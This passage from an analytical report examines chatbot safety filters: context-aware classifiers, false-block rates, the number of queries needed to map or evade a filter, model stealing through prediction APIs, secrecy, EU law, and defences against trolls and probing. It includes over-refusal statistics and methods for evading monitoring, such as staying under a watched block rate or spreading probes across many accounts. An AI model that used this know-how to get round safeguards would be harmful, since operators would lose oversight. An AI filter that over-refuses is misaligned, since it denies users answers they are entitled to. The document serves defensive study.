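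Anthropic's earlier filter checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it, which Anthropic has tested on real traffic. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could easily be luck, because at the old rate attackers would have found only about 4 weaknesses in 226,000 queries.

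The evidence on false blocks is more encouraging. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. A later version flagged only 0.05 per cent of production traffic. However, Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few people accidentally sound as if they are asking for such help. People discuss hatred and self-harm innocently much more often, so a filter for either subject would probably struggle to reach 0.05 per cent.

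Adding context can also help an ordinary filter, though not reliably. *Poly-Guard* (2025) gave Amazon's Bedrock filter legal requests, first alone and then with the chatbot's reply. In one comparison, false blocks fell from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent and the share of harmful cases caught rose from 29.6 to 31.7 per cent. In another, the share caught rose from 20 to 28 per cent, but false blocks also rose, from 2 to 4 per cent.

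An unsafe prompt can also cause a filter to misjudge a harmless reply. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and instructed the filters to judge only the reply. After the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard marked the reply as unsafe 42 percentage points more often, WildGuard 31 points and Llama Guard 4 13 points. The results for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies, hardly changed. An output check that behaved like Qwen3Guard could delete the chatbot's own polite refusals.

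Reading everything also takes a lot of computation, because the filter rereads the earlier messages each time a new one arrives. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) condensed each conversation into a short list before giving it to the filter. This cut the average text from 3,231 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to 173, and the best filter still caught 93.8 per cent of attacks. That figure doesn't count harmless conversations blocked by mistake, so a filter that blocked every conversation would score 100 per cent.

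### From test sentences to real users

GPT-4o-mini wrote the NotInject sentences to include the trigger words, so the set can't show how often people write such sentences. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 20 per cent of harmless messages with three trigger words. If one in 1,000 of the library's 10,000 messages is like that, the filter will wrongly block 2 of them. If the library runs a course on computer security and the share rises to one in ten, the filter will wrongly block 200. Most of these blocks would affect people taking the course, some of whom might be blocked every day.

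Laboratory tests usually send each sentence once and record the filter's decision, so they don't show whether a real user would reword the question, explain it, or give up. Generated conversations are also more orderly than real ones. Test designers decide in advance which conversations are harmful, while a real user may ask about a murder for a novel, then about opening hours, and then about the murder again.

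User complaints could fill part of this gap, but they are hard to verify. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that after an update in late August 2026, the filters in Google's Gemini app began reacting to isolated words. According to forum posts, the app refused fiction that mentioned blood and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

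These claims remain unconfirmed. The article has no named author, relies on forum posts and app reviews, and cites no statement from Google that the filters changed. It also dates one of its main sources, a user's tests, to 9 August in one place and to 9 September, the day after the article appeared, in another. The complaints fit what the experiments found about trigger words, but people who have just lost a story are more likely to write a review than people whose questions were answered. Google could settle the matter by running a sample of July's messages through the old and new filters and counting the harmless messages that only the new one blocks.

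## How many questions map a filter, and what secrecy is worth

Google could compare two versions of its filter directly because it owns both. Outsiders have only the chatbot's replies, and the number of replies they need to map a filter is a rough measure of how well an operator can hide its rules. That number can be calculated for a word list, but for a classifier the best evidence comes from research on spam filters and paid prediction services, and only part of it applies to chatbots.

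### From ten answers to ten thousand

Suppose the library bot's list held a single word, and a tester knew it was one of 1,024 candidates. Each message either passes or is blocked, so it works like a yes-or-no question. If the tester puts half the candidates in one message, the result shows which half contains the word. Repeatedly halving the remaining candidates this way identifies the word after ten messages in total, because 2^10 is 1,024. Trying the words one at a time would take about 512 messages on average.

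Longer lists also take a minimum number of questions to identify. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities, and *k* answers can distinguish at most 2^*k*. There are about 2^9,180 possible lists as long as Copilot's, with 1,170 entries chosen from 100,000 candidate words. To be sure of identifying the right one by any method, a tester needs at least about 9,200 answers, compared with 100,000 when trying every word separately.

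Testing candidates separately is wasteful because the results are so predictable. Only 1.2 per cent of the candidates are on the list, so a message with one candidate nearly always passes. An answer is most informative when a block and a pass are equally likely, in which case it carries 1 bit of information. If the probability of a block is *p*, the answer carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. For a single candidate word, *p* is 0.0117 and the answer carries about 0.092 bits, so 100,000 of these answers carry about as much information as 9,200 evenly balanced ones.

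Known methods come close to this minimum. Laboratories that screen blood for a rare disease pool many samples and test them together. The same mathematics would recover this list in fewer than 10,000 answers, with messages no longer than a paragraph. At one message every ten seconds, that would take a little over a day. The saving comes from planning the whole series of messages, not from any single stacked message, and few trolls would have the patience to carry it out.

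All this assumes that the filter follows a fixed list, ignores context and gives one reliable answer per message, and that the tester has no idea which words are likely. The last assumption is unrealistic, because anyone would try slurs before "umbrella". If all 1,170 entries were among 5,000 obvious candidates, the minimum would fall to about 3,900 messages, and testing every candidate separately would take only 5,000. But a tester who tried only obvious candidates would miss unexpected entries, such as "liberal" on Copilot's list.

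How a filter displays a block can matter even more. If it masks only the listed words and leaves the rest of the message readable, each message reveals which of its words are on the list. A thousand messages of 100 words would then cover all 100,000 candidates. An operator who masks words this way should assume that the list is effectively public.

Other features make testing harder. The library bot gives the same stock reply for its word list and its classifier, and a message crammed with candidate words might trigger the classifier even if none of them is on the list. Rules triggered only by two words together, like many of WeChat's, are even harder to find. A filter that classifies whole sentences in context has no word list to recover.

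### When some of the answers are wrong

An operator could reverse some of the filter's decisions at random to spoil a tester's results, but this is less effective than one might hope. If 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, each answer provides only 0.53 times as much information as a reliable one (1 minus 0.47, the formula's value for a probability of 0.1), so the minimum number of questions rises by a factor of only about 1.9. Many operators would refuse to let harmful messages through on purpose and would only add false blocks, which increases the minimum even less. The table gives the minimum for the list of 1,170 words.

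| Errors the operator adds | Fewest answers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9,200 |
| Blocks 10 per cent of messages that should pass | 12,000 |
| Reverses 10 per cent of all decisions | 17,300 |
| Reverses 20 per cent of all decisions | 33,000 |

Reversing a random tenth of the classifier's decisions would make a tester send twice as many messages, but ordinary users would meet the same errors. With the classifier's threshold at 0.8, the library's 10,000 messages produced 99 false blocks and 20 misses. The reversals would raise these to about 1,070 false blocks and 26 misses, so the library would turn away roughly one harmless question in nine.

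A tester can also repeat a question and take the majority result. Asking five times reduces a 10 per cent error rate to below 1 per cent. The operator could prevent this by making the filter repeat the same error whenever it receives the same text, but then an innocent user whose question triggered an error would get the wrong result on every attempt, while a tester could reword the question to avoid the repeated error.

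Chatbots already produce some of this noise because trained refusals and output blocks vary from one try to the next. Because of this variation, mapping a filter takes more questions, but a persistent user also has more chances to get past it.

### A thousand tries at one in a thousand

If *n* independent attempts each have a probability *p* of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.001 and a thousand attempts, this is 63 per cent. A filter ten times better, with *p* at 0.0001, reduces the chance to 9.5 per cent, but ten thousand attempts bring it back to 63 per cent. One success is enough for a troll who wants a screenshot, but is of little use to someone trying to map the filter.

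Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a filter lets through one wording in a thousand and always treats the same wording the same way. Someone who picks a wording at random and sends it a thousand times has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, not the 63 per cent that independent attempts would give. Most of the input filters that Ablove and colleagues tested behaved much like this.

But people rarely keep repeating the same attempt. Many of the Roblox players reworded a masked message, and a person who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first. People also share what worked, so after one success the next person may be almost certain to succeed. Operators learn too, and may add a rule or suspend an account before the thousandth attempt. The actual chance could therefore be higher or lower than 63 per cent. Still, a miss rate that looks tiny in a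 test can produce regular failures in public, where people make millions of attempts.

### Learning a spam filter by testing it

Computer scientists studied how much a filter's answers reveal long before chatbots had filters worth testing. Earlier work on spam had assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead assumed that he can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. He also has an ideal sales pitch, and every word he changes makes it less effective. He wants to find a version of the pitch that gets through with few changes, rather than learn the filter's whole rule.

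The simplest rule blocks any message that contains a word on a list. Lowd and Meek show that with *n* candidate words, *n* tests recover this rule exactly, one per word. If the filter blocks only messages that contain *k* particular words together, the number of tests grows as *n*^*k*. For some more complicated rules, the spammer can only search blindly.

Their most useful results concern linear classifiers, which give each word a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The library bot's classifier did this with the words "slavery", "war" and "suicide". If words can only be present or absent, even finding out whether a given word ever affects the result is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the total almost exactly to the threshold,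 and there may be an enormous number of combinations to check.

Even if he never learns the rule, the spammer can still use a manageable number of tests to find a message that passes and needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends this result to a wider family of filters, again without reconstructing the boundary between blocked and passed messages. Keeping a filter's details secret therefore doesn't necessarily make it hard to get past.

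Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters they had built from 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One set its weights with a method called naive Bayes and the other with maximum entropy. The filters used nearly 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could choose only from a dictionary of 23,000 words or a list of 1,000.

| Filter | Words available | Median words changed | Median tests |
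|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 9,000 |

Spammers could evade the maximum-entropy filter almost as easily without knowing most of its features. A spammer with 1,000 random words had to change only two more words than one with the whole dictionary, and needed less than a tenth as many tests.

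These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer could not begin because no change to the words in the body of the message affected the result. This happened in 16.3 per cent of runs with naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent with maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think that a real spammer could usually have started from a different pair of messages. The filters were also strict, blocking 10 per cent of legitimate mail. But the researchers designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to save tests, so an experienced spammer could have used fewer.

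### Copying a model through its public interface

Some services return a score as well as a decision, which makes copying far easier. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested services from Amazon and BigML that let customers train a model and query it over the internet. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and they reported their findings to the companies.

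Logistic regression, a common type of model, calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the conversion and recover the sum. Each answer then gives an equation in the unknown weights, and a model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable questions are enough to solve for them all. Researchers copied an Amazon-hosted model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for 7 cents. They also copied two decision trees, which sort cases through a series of branching questions, from BigML with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All these copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

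The obvious defence is to return only the decision, without the scores. For models with two possible results, this raised the average number of queries needed to copy the model about fiftyfold, to 2,050. Those queries still cost only about 20 cents at Amazon's price at the time. A more efficient method needed 827 queries on average and produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99 per cent of inputs. For more complicated models, hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by up to 100.

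If the library bot displayed its classifier's scores, a question about slavery alone would reveal its score of 0.3. With only blocks and passes, the tester sees that any two of the student's subjects pass and that all three together are blocked. Under a threshold of 0.8, a tester who guesses that the subjects count equally can infer that each scores at least 0.27 and less than 0.4. More tests would narrow the range, but they would have to include other subjects whose scores are also unknown.

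### Where language models differ

The conditions in these papers are simpler than those a tester faces with a chatbot. Lowd and Meek assume that a tester can add or remove one feature and leave the others unchanged, but removing "not" from a sentence changes what the other words mean. A linear filter with 100,000 words has 100,001 numbers to recover, while even the modest open model that Yao and colleagues trained to imitate commercial safeguards has about 8 billion. Nobody will recover the numbers in a commercial classifier of that size from its blocks and passes. An outsider can train a substitute that behaves similarly, but not an exact copy like those of the Amazon models.

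A chatbot's answers are also harder to interpret. The spammer knows whether a message reached the test account, but a chatbot user may not know which filter, if any, caused a refusal. Lowd and Meek left open how their results would hold up if a filter gave inconsistent answers or its owner frequently retrained it, and both are common with chatbots.

These differences mostly make the rules harder to learn. They do much less to prevent evasion, because the same request can be worded in so many ways. A spammer loses something with each word he changes, since customers still have to read the advertisement, but a person questioning a chatbot can reword the whole request and lose nothing if the answer is the same. The gap in difficulty that Lowd and Meek found between learning a rule and evading it is therefore probably wider for chatbots than for spam filters, although their proofs don't cover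 chatbots.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that it makes a filter harder to map. An attacker needs no tests to learn a published list of 1,170 words, but needs close to 10,000 if the list stays on the operator's servers. Under a limit of 100 messages a day, that many tests would take one account about 100 days, or 100 accounts one day. The tests also have to pass through the operator's system, where someone may notice them. GitHub lost this advantage with Copilot by sending the coded list to every customer.

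Tramèr and colleagues accept that secrecy is valuable for spam and fraud filters, since someone who learns the model can often avoid detection. But they dispute the assumption that a model stays secret once the public can query it. Their results support a modest case for secrecy. Hiding the scores meant that copying the model took many more queries, and it would have stopped someone limited to a few dozen.

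Secrecy also gives the operator time to change the list. Suppose the operator replaces a tenth of the 1,170 entries after somebody has recovered them all. A tester who knows the old list and the number of changes needs at least about 1,850 new answers to update it, a fifth of the original minimum. For a plain word list, this partly answers the question that Lowd and Meek left open about changing filters. Most of the old list remains useful to the tester, but keeping it current takes steady work. An operator who leaves the list unchanged for two years gains little from the delay.

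### The case against it

Every visible block reveals a little of the rule behind it, and the operator can't undo that. Users of a popular chatbot unintentionally test its filter millions of times. Most never compare the answers, but the people who exposed ChatGPT's blocked names did. A filter is therefore hardest to keep secret where it blocks the most. The owner of a leaked password can replace it without affecting anyone else, but an operator can't change a word list much without changing what the chatbot blocks.

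Secrecy harms people who are wrongly blocked more than it harms attackers. An attacker who expects to send 10,000 messages can tolerate not knowing the rule, but a reader who wants a book about a massacre may send two and leave. If a single word in her 20-word question caused the block, she could find it in about five tries by testing half the words at a time, but she probably wouldn't think to do that. The programmers whose suggestions stopped in files about gender were no more likely to find the cause. When users can't describe a fault, the operator may not learn of it.

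The oldest objection to relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Designers have mostly followed this principle since, publishing their methods and keeping only the keys secret.

The argument for publishing a cipher's design doesn't transfer neatly to content filters, because a filter has no key. A cipher's key is short, easy to change and too random to guess, and it stays secret when the design is published. The secret part of a filter is the rule itself, which anyone can test by sending a message, so publishing it would leave nothing secret. A published word list would do almost nothing to stop a person who wanted to evade it, though it would still stop people who typed a slur without thinking.

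The principle is still a good test of what an operator relies on. If a librarian's safety depends on strangers not knowing which questions the bot blocks, blocking more questions won't fix the problem. A bot without access to the staff rota can't reveal when she finishes work, even to a stranger who knows how the filter works. Secrecy is worth keeping where it takes little effort and losing it would be a nuisance. If a leak of the rules would be disastrous, the operator should assume it will happen.

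### Categories, thresholds and scores

Operators could publish what a filter covers and withhold the details. Announcing that the library bot filters hatred, threats and sexual material would reveal almost nothing, because anyone would guess it. Users would know what to expect, and they would have grounds to complain if the bot also blocked questions about history.

Naming the category each time the bot blocks a message reveals more about the filter. With four categories, a message can have five results instead of two, so each answer can carry up to 2.3 times as much information. In theory, the minimum number of questions for the long list could drop from 9,200 to about 4,000, though the actual reduction would be smaller because the five results are never equally common. Revealing this much seems acceptable if it lets a student learn that the bot misclassified her question about lynching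 as a threat, except perhaps in a weapons filter, where few innocent people would benefit.

The threshold can be public too, as it is for Microsoft's default filters. An operator could also reasonably publish the categories and the measured rate of false blocks, while keeping the list entries private. It should withhold the individual scores, because access to scores cut the number of queries needed from a few thousand to a few dozen in the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues.

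### Whether EU law requires reasons

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* already limits secrecy for services that handle what users write. Article 14 requires providers of "intermediary services" to describe in their terms any restrictions on information that users provide, including their moderation policies and tools and any algorithmic decision-making. This comes close to requiring them to publish the categories they filter, but the article's wording does not call for a word list or a threshold.

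Article 17, reproduced online in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting service to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes, hides or demotes information they provided on the grounds that it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. If this applied to chatbots, a stock reply like "Please ask a member of staff" would be hard to defend.

Whether it applies depends on the phrases "hosting service" and "information they provided". A hosting service stores information at the user's request. In *Between search and platform* (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT does this with prompts, because people expect to return to their conversations. They argue the same for custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that paying users can build and share. They accept that the chatbot's own replies don't qualify. They also report an opposing view from Hacker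 and colleagues, that users of such models request information and can hardly be said to provide it. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo also find that chatbots fit the law's categories badly, since only the prompt comes from the user, but they would like the law to apply anyway.

Even if Lorente and Gardhouse are right, the duty to give reasons would cover much less than users might expect. If OpenAI removed a custom GPT for breaking its terms, it would probably have to explain why. If an output check deletes a reply, as happened with "David Mayer", Article 17 as worded doesn't seem to apply, because the deleted text came from the model, not the user. It is unclear whether the duty covers a block on the user's own message, because she provided the text, but it may still be in her chat history and she has lost only an answer. The argument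 also depends on the service storing conversations, so the operator of a help bot that kept none would have a good case that the duty doesn't apply at all.

The European Commission has since brought ChatGPT under stricter supervision without settling this. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated 31 August 2026, classifies ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gives it until January 2027 to meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors and fundamental rights. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts and can search the web, and notes that the law's general obligations applied before the designation.

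The law doesn't explicitly classify search engines as hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they are, but acknowledge that scholars disagree. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation also rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. They consider it unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, though OpenAI may have to include it in its risk assessment as a "related system". For now, it is uncertain whether European users have a right to know why ChatGPT refused their question.

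Roblox is a clearer case. The Commission designated it as an online platform on the same day, and the law expressly counts platforms as hosting services. When Roblox masks a player's message, it restricts text that the player wrote. If Roblox stores that text, Article 17 seems to fit well, and a row of hash signs does little to provide the statement of reasons it requires.

The designation may help auditors more than it helps individual users. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that it subjects OpenAI to the law's data access rules, which let vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's measures against them are adequate. A researcher could then ask for the rate of false blocks on questions about religion or health, which would otherwise take thousands of test messages to estimate. OpenAI would not have to make its filter rules public. It could still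 object that the designation is based on search and doesn't cover the chat filters.

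## Tests of defences against trolls and probing

Operators who can't rely on keeping a filter secret can still limit what hostile users achieve. They can keep trolls from influencing how a bot learns, watch for people who test the filter, or make the filter harder to beat. Researchers have tested some of these defences on real traffic and others only on artificial data, and a few are still untested proposals.

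### BlenderBot 3 and its users' ratings

Tay learned from whoever talked to it. In August 2022 Meta tried a more careful approach with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta wanted to use the public's conversations and ratings to improve the bot, but the model didn't learn during conversations. Meta planned to retrain it in large batches, and the researchers wrote that nobody should release a retrained version before studying its safety. The delay gave Meta time to find and remove what trolls had contributed.

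A classifier and a word list checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and if either flagged a problem, the bot changed the subject. Users could mark each reply with a thumbs up or down and choose a reason. In the early results, they marked about 15 of the large model's 9,197 replies (0.16 per cent) as rude or inappropriate. Paid reviewers judged 31 per cent of the users' messages to be bad, and 42 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of all user messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

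The users' ratings were not very reliable. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), paid reviewers thought that 45.8 per cent of the replies users had marked "inappropriate" were good. Trolls can't explain most of this disagreement, because the figure was 44 per cent in ordinary conversations and 50 per cent in hostile ones. A thumbs up also added little information, since reviewers approved of 89.7 per cent of the replies that users liked and 82.5 per cent of those that nobody had rated.

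Xu and colleagues called a conversation "adversarial" if the safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. Of 227,637 conversations, 60,128 (26 per cent) met this definition. The researchers admit that the threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages. Still, reviewers found 2.4 per cent of the bot's replies inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent in ordinary ones.

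Meta then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on this material. Reviewers judged 94.4 per cent of its replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original. A bot can evidently improve by learning from a public that includes many trolls. But the training also used the paid reviewers' judgements, so the improvement can't be attributed to the public's ratings alone.

### Judging a user by twenty messages

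A single hostile-looking message is poor evidence that someone is a troll. Suppose 2 per cent of the library bot's users are trolls, and a classifier flags 40 per cent of their messages as hostile, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else's. If 1,000 users send one message each, the classifier will flag 8 messages from the 20 trolls and 49 from the other 980 users. Only 8 of the 57 flagged messages, or 14 per cent, come from trolls.

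The odds that a user is a troll start at 2 to 98 and change quickly with further messages. Each hostile-looking message multiplies them by 8 (40 divided by 5), and each ordinary-looking one by about 0.63 (60 divided by 95). After *n* messages, *h* of them hostile-looking, the odds are (2/98) × 8^*h* × 0.63^(*n* − *h*). A user who has sent 20 messages is almost certainly not a troll if only one looked hostile. The probability of being a troll is 5 per cent if four did, 40 per cent if five did, 90 per cent if six did and over 99 per cent if eight did.

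The classifier's mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people, but the calculation assumes they fall on ordinary users at random. A student who spends an afternoon asking about lynching could easily send eight messages that look hostile, and the formula would assign her the same probability of being a troll as it would a real one. Looking at more of her messages would not help if the classifier misclassified them all for the same reason.

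### Artificial trolls in SafetyMix

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether judging users works better than judging messages. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, simulates a company that trains a safety classifier on messages its users have labelled safe or unsafe. They took messages that paid workers had written and labelled, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and made half of the users trolls by changing their labels. Ordinary trolls reversed 80 per cent of their labels. Some others labelled everything safe or chose labels at random. "Gaslight" trolls supplied only unsafe messages written to be hard to recognise, and labelled them safe.

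To find bad labels, the researchers divided the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. A label was suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. One method removed each suspicious message. Another removed all messages from users with too many suspicious labels. A combined method removed the worst users' messages first, then any suspicious messages from the rest. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on a clean test set, counting errors on safe and unsafe messages equally.

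| Data removed before training | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who call everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Suspicious users and messages | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Trolls' bad data, using the answer key | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

In tests by Ju and colleagues, the combined method worked best, but removing whole users was never better than removing single messages and was often worse. Their conclusion that methods that judge users work best therefore holds only for the combined method. An ordinary troll still labels a fifth of the messages correctly, so removing the troll also removes good data, and each test had only about 200 training messages to begin with. A user's record seems to help most when it prompts a closer check of each of their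 messages.

Even the combined method was imprecise against ordinary trolls. It caught 83 per cent of the bad data, but only 54 per cent of what it removed was bad. It also made the classifier slightly worse when there were no trolls. Few services have a user base that is half trolls. The benefit must disappear at some lower share, but the experiments don't identify that share.

None of the methods beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the disguised messages, so the model had little basis for detecting them. Real trolls do much the same thing when they praise a bot for a subtly offensive answer.

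The researchers also tried the idea on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. A score that took the user's other messages into account was better at finding bad messages than one based on each message alone. But a message counted as bad if reviewers didn't consider it a good response, so the test could count a confused user who went off topic as a troll.

A company can avoid much of this problem by not letting the public label its training data. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers, the weapons filters described earlier, on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, so trolls can't corrupt them by voting. But artificial examples may not resemble what people really type. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers.

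### Spotting people who probe

Someone mapping a word list also leaves a record over many messages. A tester learns the most from messages that are as likely to be blocked as allowed, so an efficient tester will have about half of their messages blocked. The library bot's classifier normally blocks only 1.8 per cent, so a few dozen messages from one account would be enough to show the difference.

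A tester who expects the block rate to be watched can choose messages that usually pass and stay at the normal rate of 1.8 per cent. Each answer then gives only about 0.13 bits of information instead of 1. For the list of 1,170 words, the minimum number of messages rises from about 9,200 to about 71,000. Watching the block rate could therefore make probing take nearly eight times as many messages, even if it catches nobody. This is a much bigger effect than that of adding random errors.

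A tester can get around this by using many accounts. With 20 messages from each, the efficient tester would need 460 accounts, and each would give the operator little evidence. A daily limit per account has the same weakness. The operator could look for accounts that share payment details or a network address, or that send closely related messages. These links are often misleading, though. For example, everyone in a university library may appear to have the same network address.

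Yao and colleagues, who trained copies of commercial safeguards, suggest three countermeasures. Operators could monitor sequences of requests for signs of probing, withhold or blur their answers to suspicious ones, and keep changing the filter's rules. The paper doesn't test any of them. Its own results suggest that monitoring would have to work early. In one case, the copy of ChatGPT's safeguards had made 73 per cent of its eventual progress after 120 of 600 training rounds, so blocking the account at that point would have left the attacker with a fairly good copy. (That figure is rough, because the paper's formula for progress appears to be upside down.)

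#### Suspending repeat offenders

The simplest response to repeated blocks is to suspend the account. Suppose the library suspends anyone who is blocked three times in 20 messages. A troll whose messages are blocked 40 per cent of the time will almost certainly be suspended. An ordinary user, with a 1 per cent chance of a false block on each message, has about a one in a thousand chance of being suspended. But if the subject of the student's coursework raises her rate of false blocks to 20 per cent, she has a 79 per cent chance of being suspended.

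This is a strong argument against automatic suspension, though not against keeping count. An operator can respond in ways that do less harm if it has misjudged a user. Ignoring a user's ratings when retraining a bot does not harm that user, so the operator can do it on weak evidence. Slowing down an account is a nuisance to the user. Before closing an account, the operator should have someone read the messages and should give the user a way to appeal.

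Shared accounts make the count less reliable. If one troll and nine ordinary people use the same library login equally, about 8.5 per cent of its messages will look hostile, which is close enough to the ordinary rate of 5 per cent that the troll is hard to detect. Suspending the account would also punish the nine other people. The library could judge each session separately, but each judgement would then rest on fewer messages. For a shared account, blocking individual messages would probably work better than suspension.

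Keeping a long record of what people ask is also a serious intrusion, particularly in a library. The calculation for trolls uses only two numbers: how many messages the user has sent and how many looked hostile. The library could keep those numbers for a few weeks and delete the text, but if it deletes the text immediately, nobody can later check whether the student's messages were really hostile. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only the flagged messages for a short time and let the user see them.

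Researchers are the hardest case because their messages can look just like an attacker's. Operators can offer them an approved way to test, as Anthropic does for weapons-related attacks by paying people to look for weaknesses. But a company is less likely to invite an audit of its political refusals, and an auditor who needs permission is not fully independent. Operators could at least promise not to punish good-faith testing that harms nobody, and restore a suspended account when the researcher explains what happened.

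### Two checks at the cost of a small one

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic provide some of the best measurements of a filter under sustained attack. Reading each reply together with the conversation took 50% more computing than Anthropic's older filter. The researchers reduced this by putting a check that uses little computing in front of one that uses more. The first check reads everything and passes anything suspicious to the second, which helps decide whether to block it. A false alarm at the first check therefore uses some extra computing time, but the user still gets an answer.

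In the final version, the first check needs little computation. It is a probe, a small classifier that uses numbers the chatbot's model has already calculated while writing. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, where the system gave the two checks' scores nearly equal weight. The table compares the four systems. Its third column gives the number of attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

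| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One check that reads the conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

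The saving in computing is very large, but the improvement in security is harder to judge. Attackers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and they would have found between one and two at the rate of the two systems before it. That difference is too small to show that the final system is better. Together, the three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the old rate and harder to attribute to chance. However, Anthropic changed the test questions and the payments between some rounds, and the systems protected different models.

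Refusals fell by less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported for the original classifiers, but the first figure is the share of queries refused and the second is the increase in refusals in a sample of conversations. The paper's table gives 0.073 per cent for the older design, so the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than that design and slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

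The system ran in the background on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, and would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. This is an upper limit on the rate of false blocks, because some of those queries presumably deserved refusal.

The design also counters filters' tendency to overreact to one alarming phrase. In training, Anthropic's probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one outlying score can't cause it to flag a whole reply. But the probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. These errors would affect users such as chemistry students if the second stage didn't correct them.

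No version was unbeatable. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find attacks on the third system that worked across the range of test questions. The one serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average rate of about 114 an hour. Few ordinary customers send thousands of suspicious messages about weapons, so an operator that also reviewed accounts would have a good chance of noticing the attacker before the attack worked. This supports combining the two defences rather than relying on either alone.

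### Whether to refuse, rewrite or say nothing

Hu and colleagues, who compared filters placed before and after the model, also measured how often users received a useful reply, meaning a relevant and harmless one. This happened in 94.0 per cent of exchanges without a filter, 85.7 per cent with an output check, 47.8 per cent with an input check and 45.8 per cent with both.

They suggest that an operator first decide how many harmful replies it can tolerate, then choose the most useful arrangement within that limit. For their deliberately nasty messages, the output check is the best choice if the operator can accept harmful replies in 2.4 per cent of exchanges. A limit of 2 per cent would require the input check, and a limit of 1 per cent would require both.

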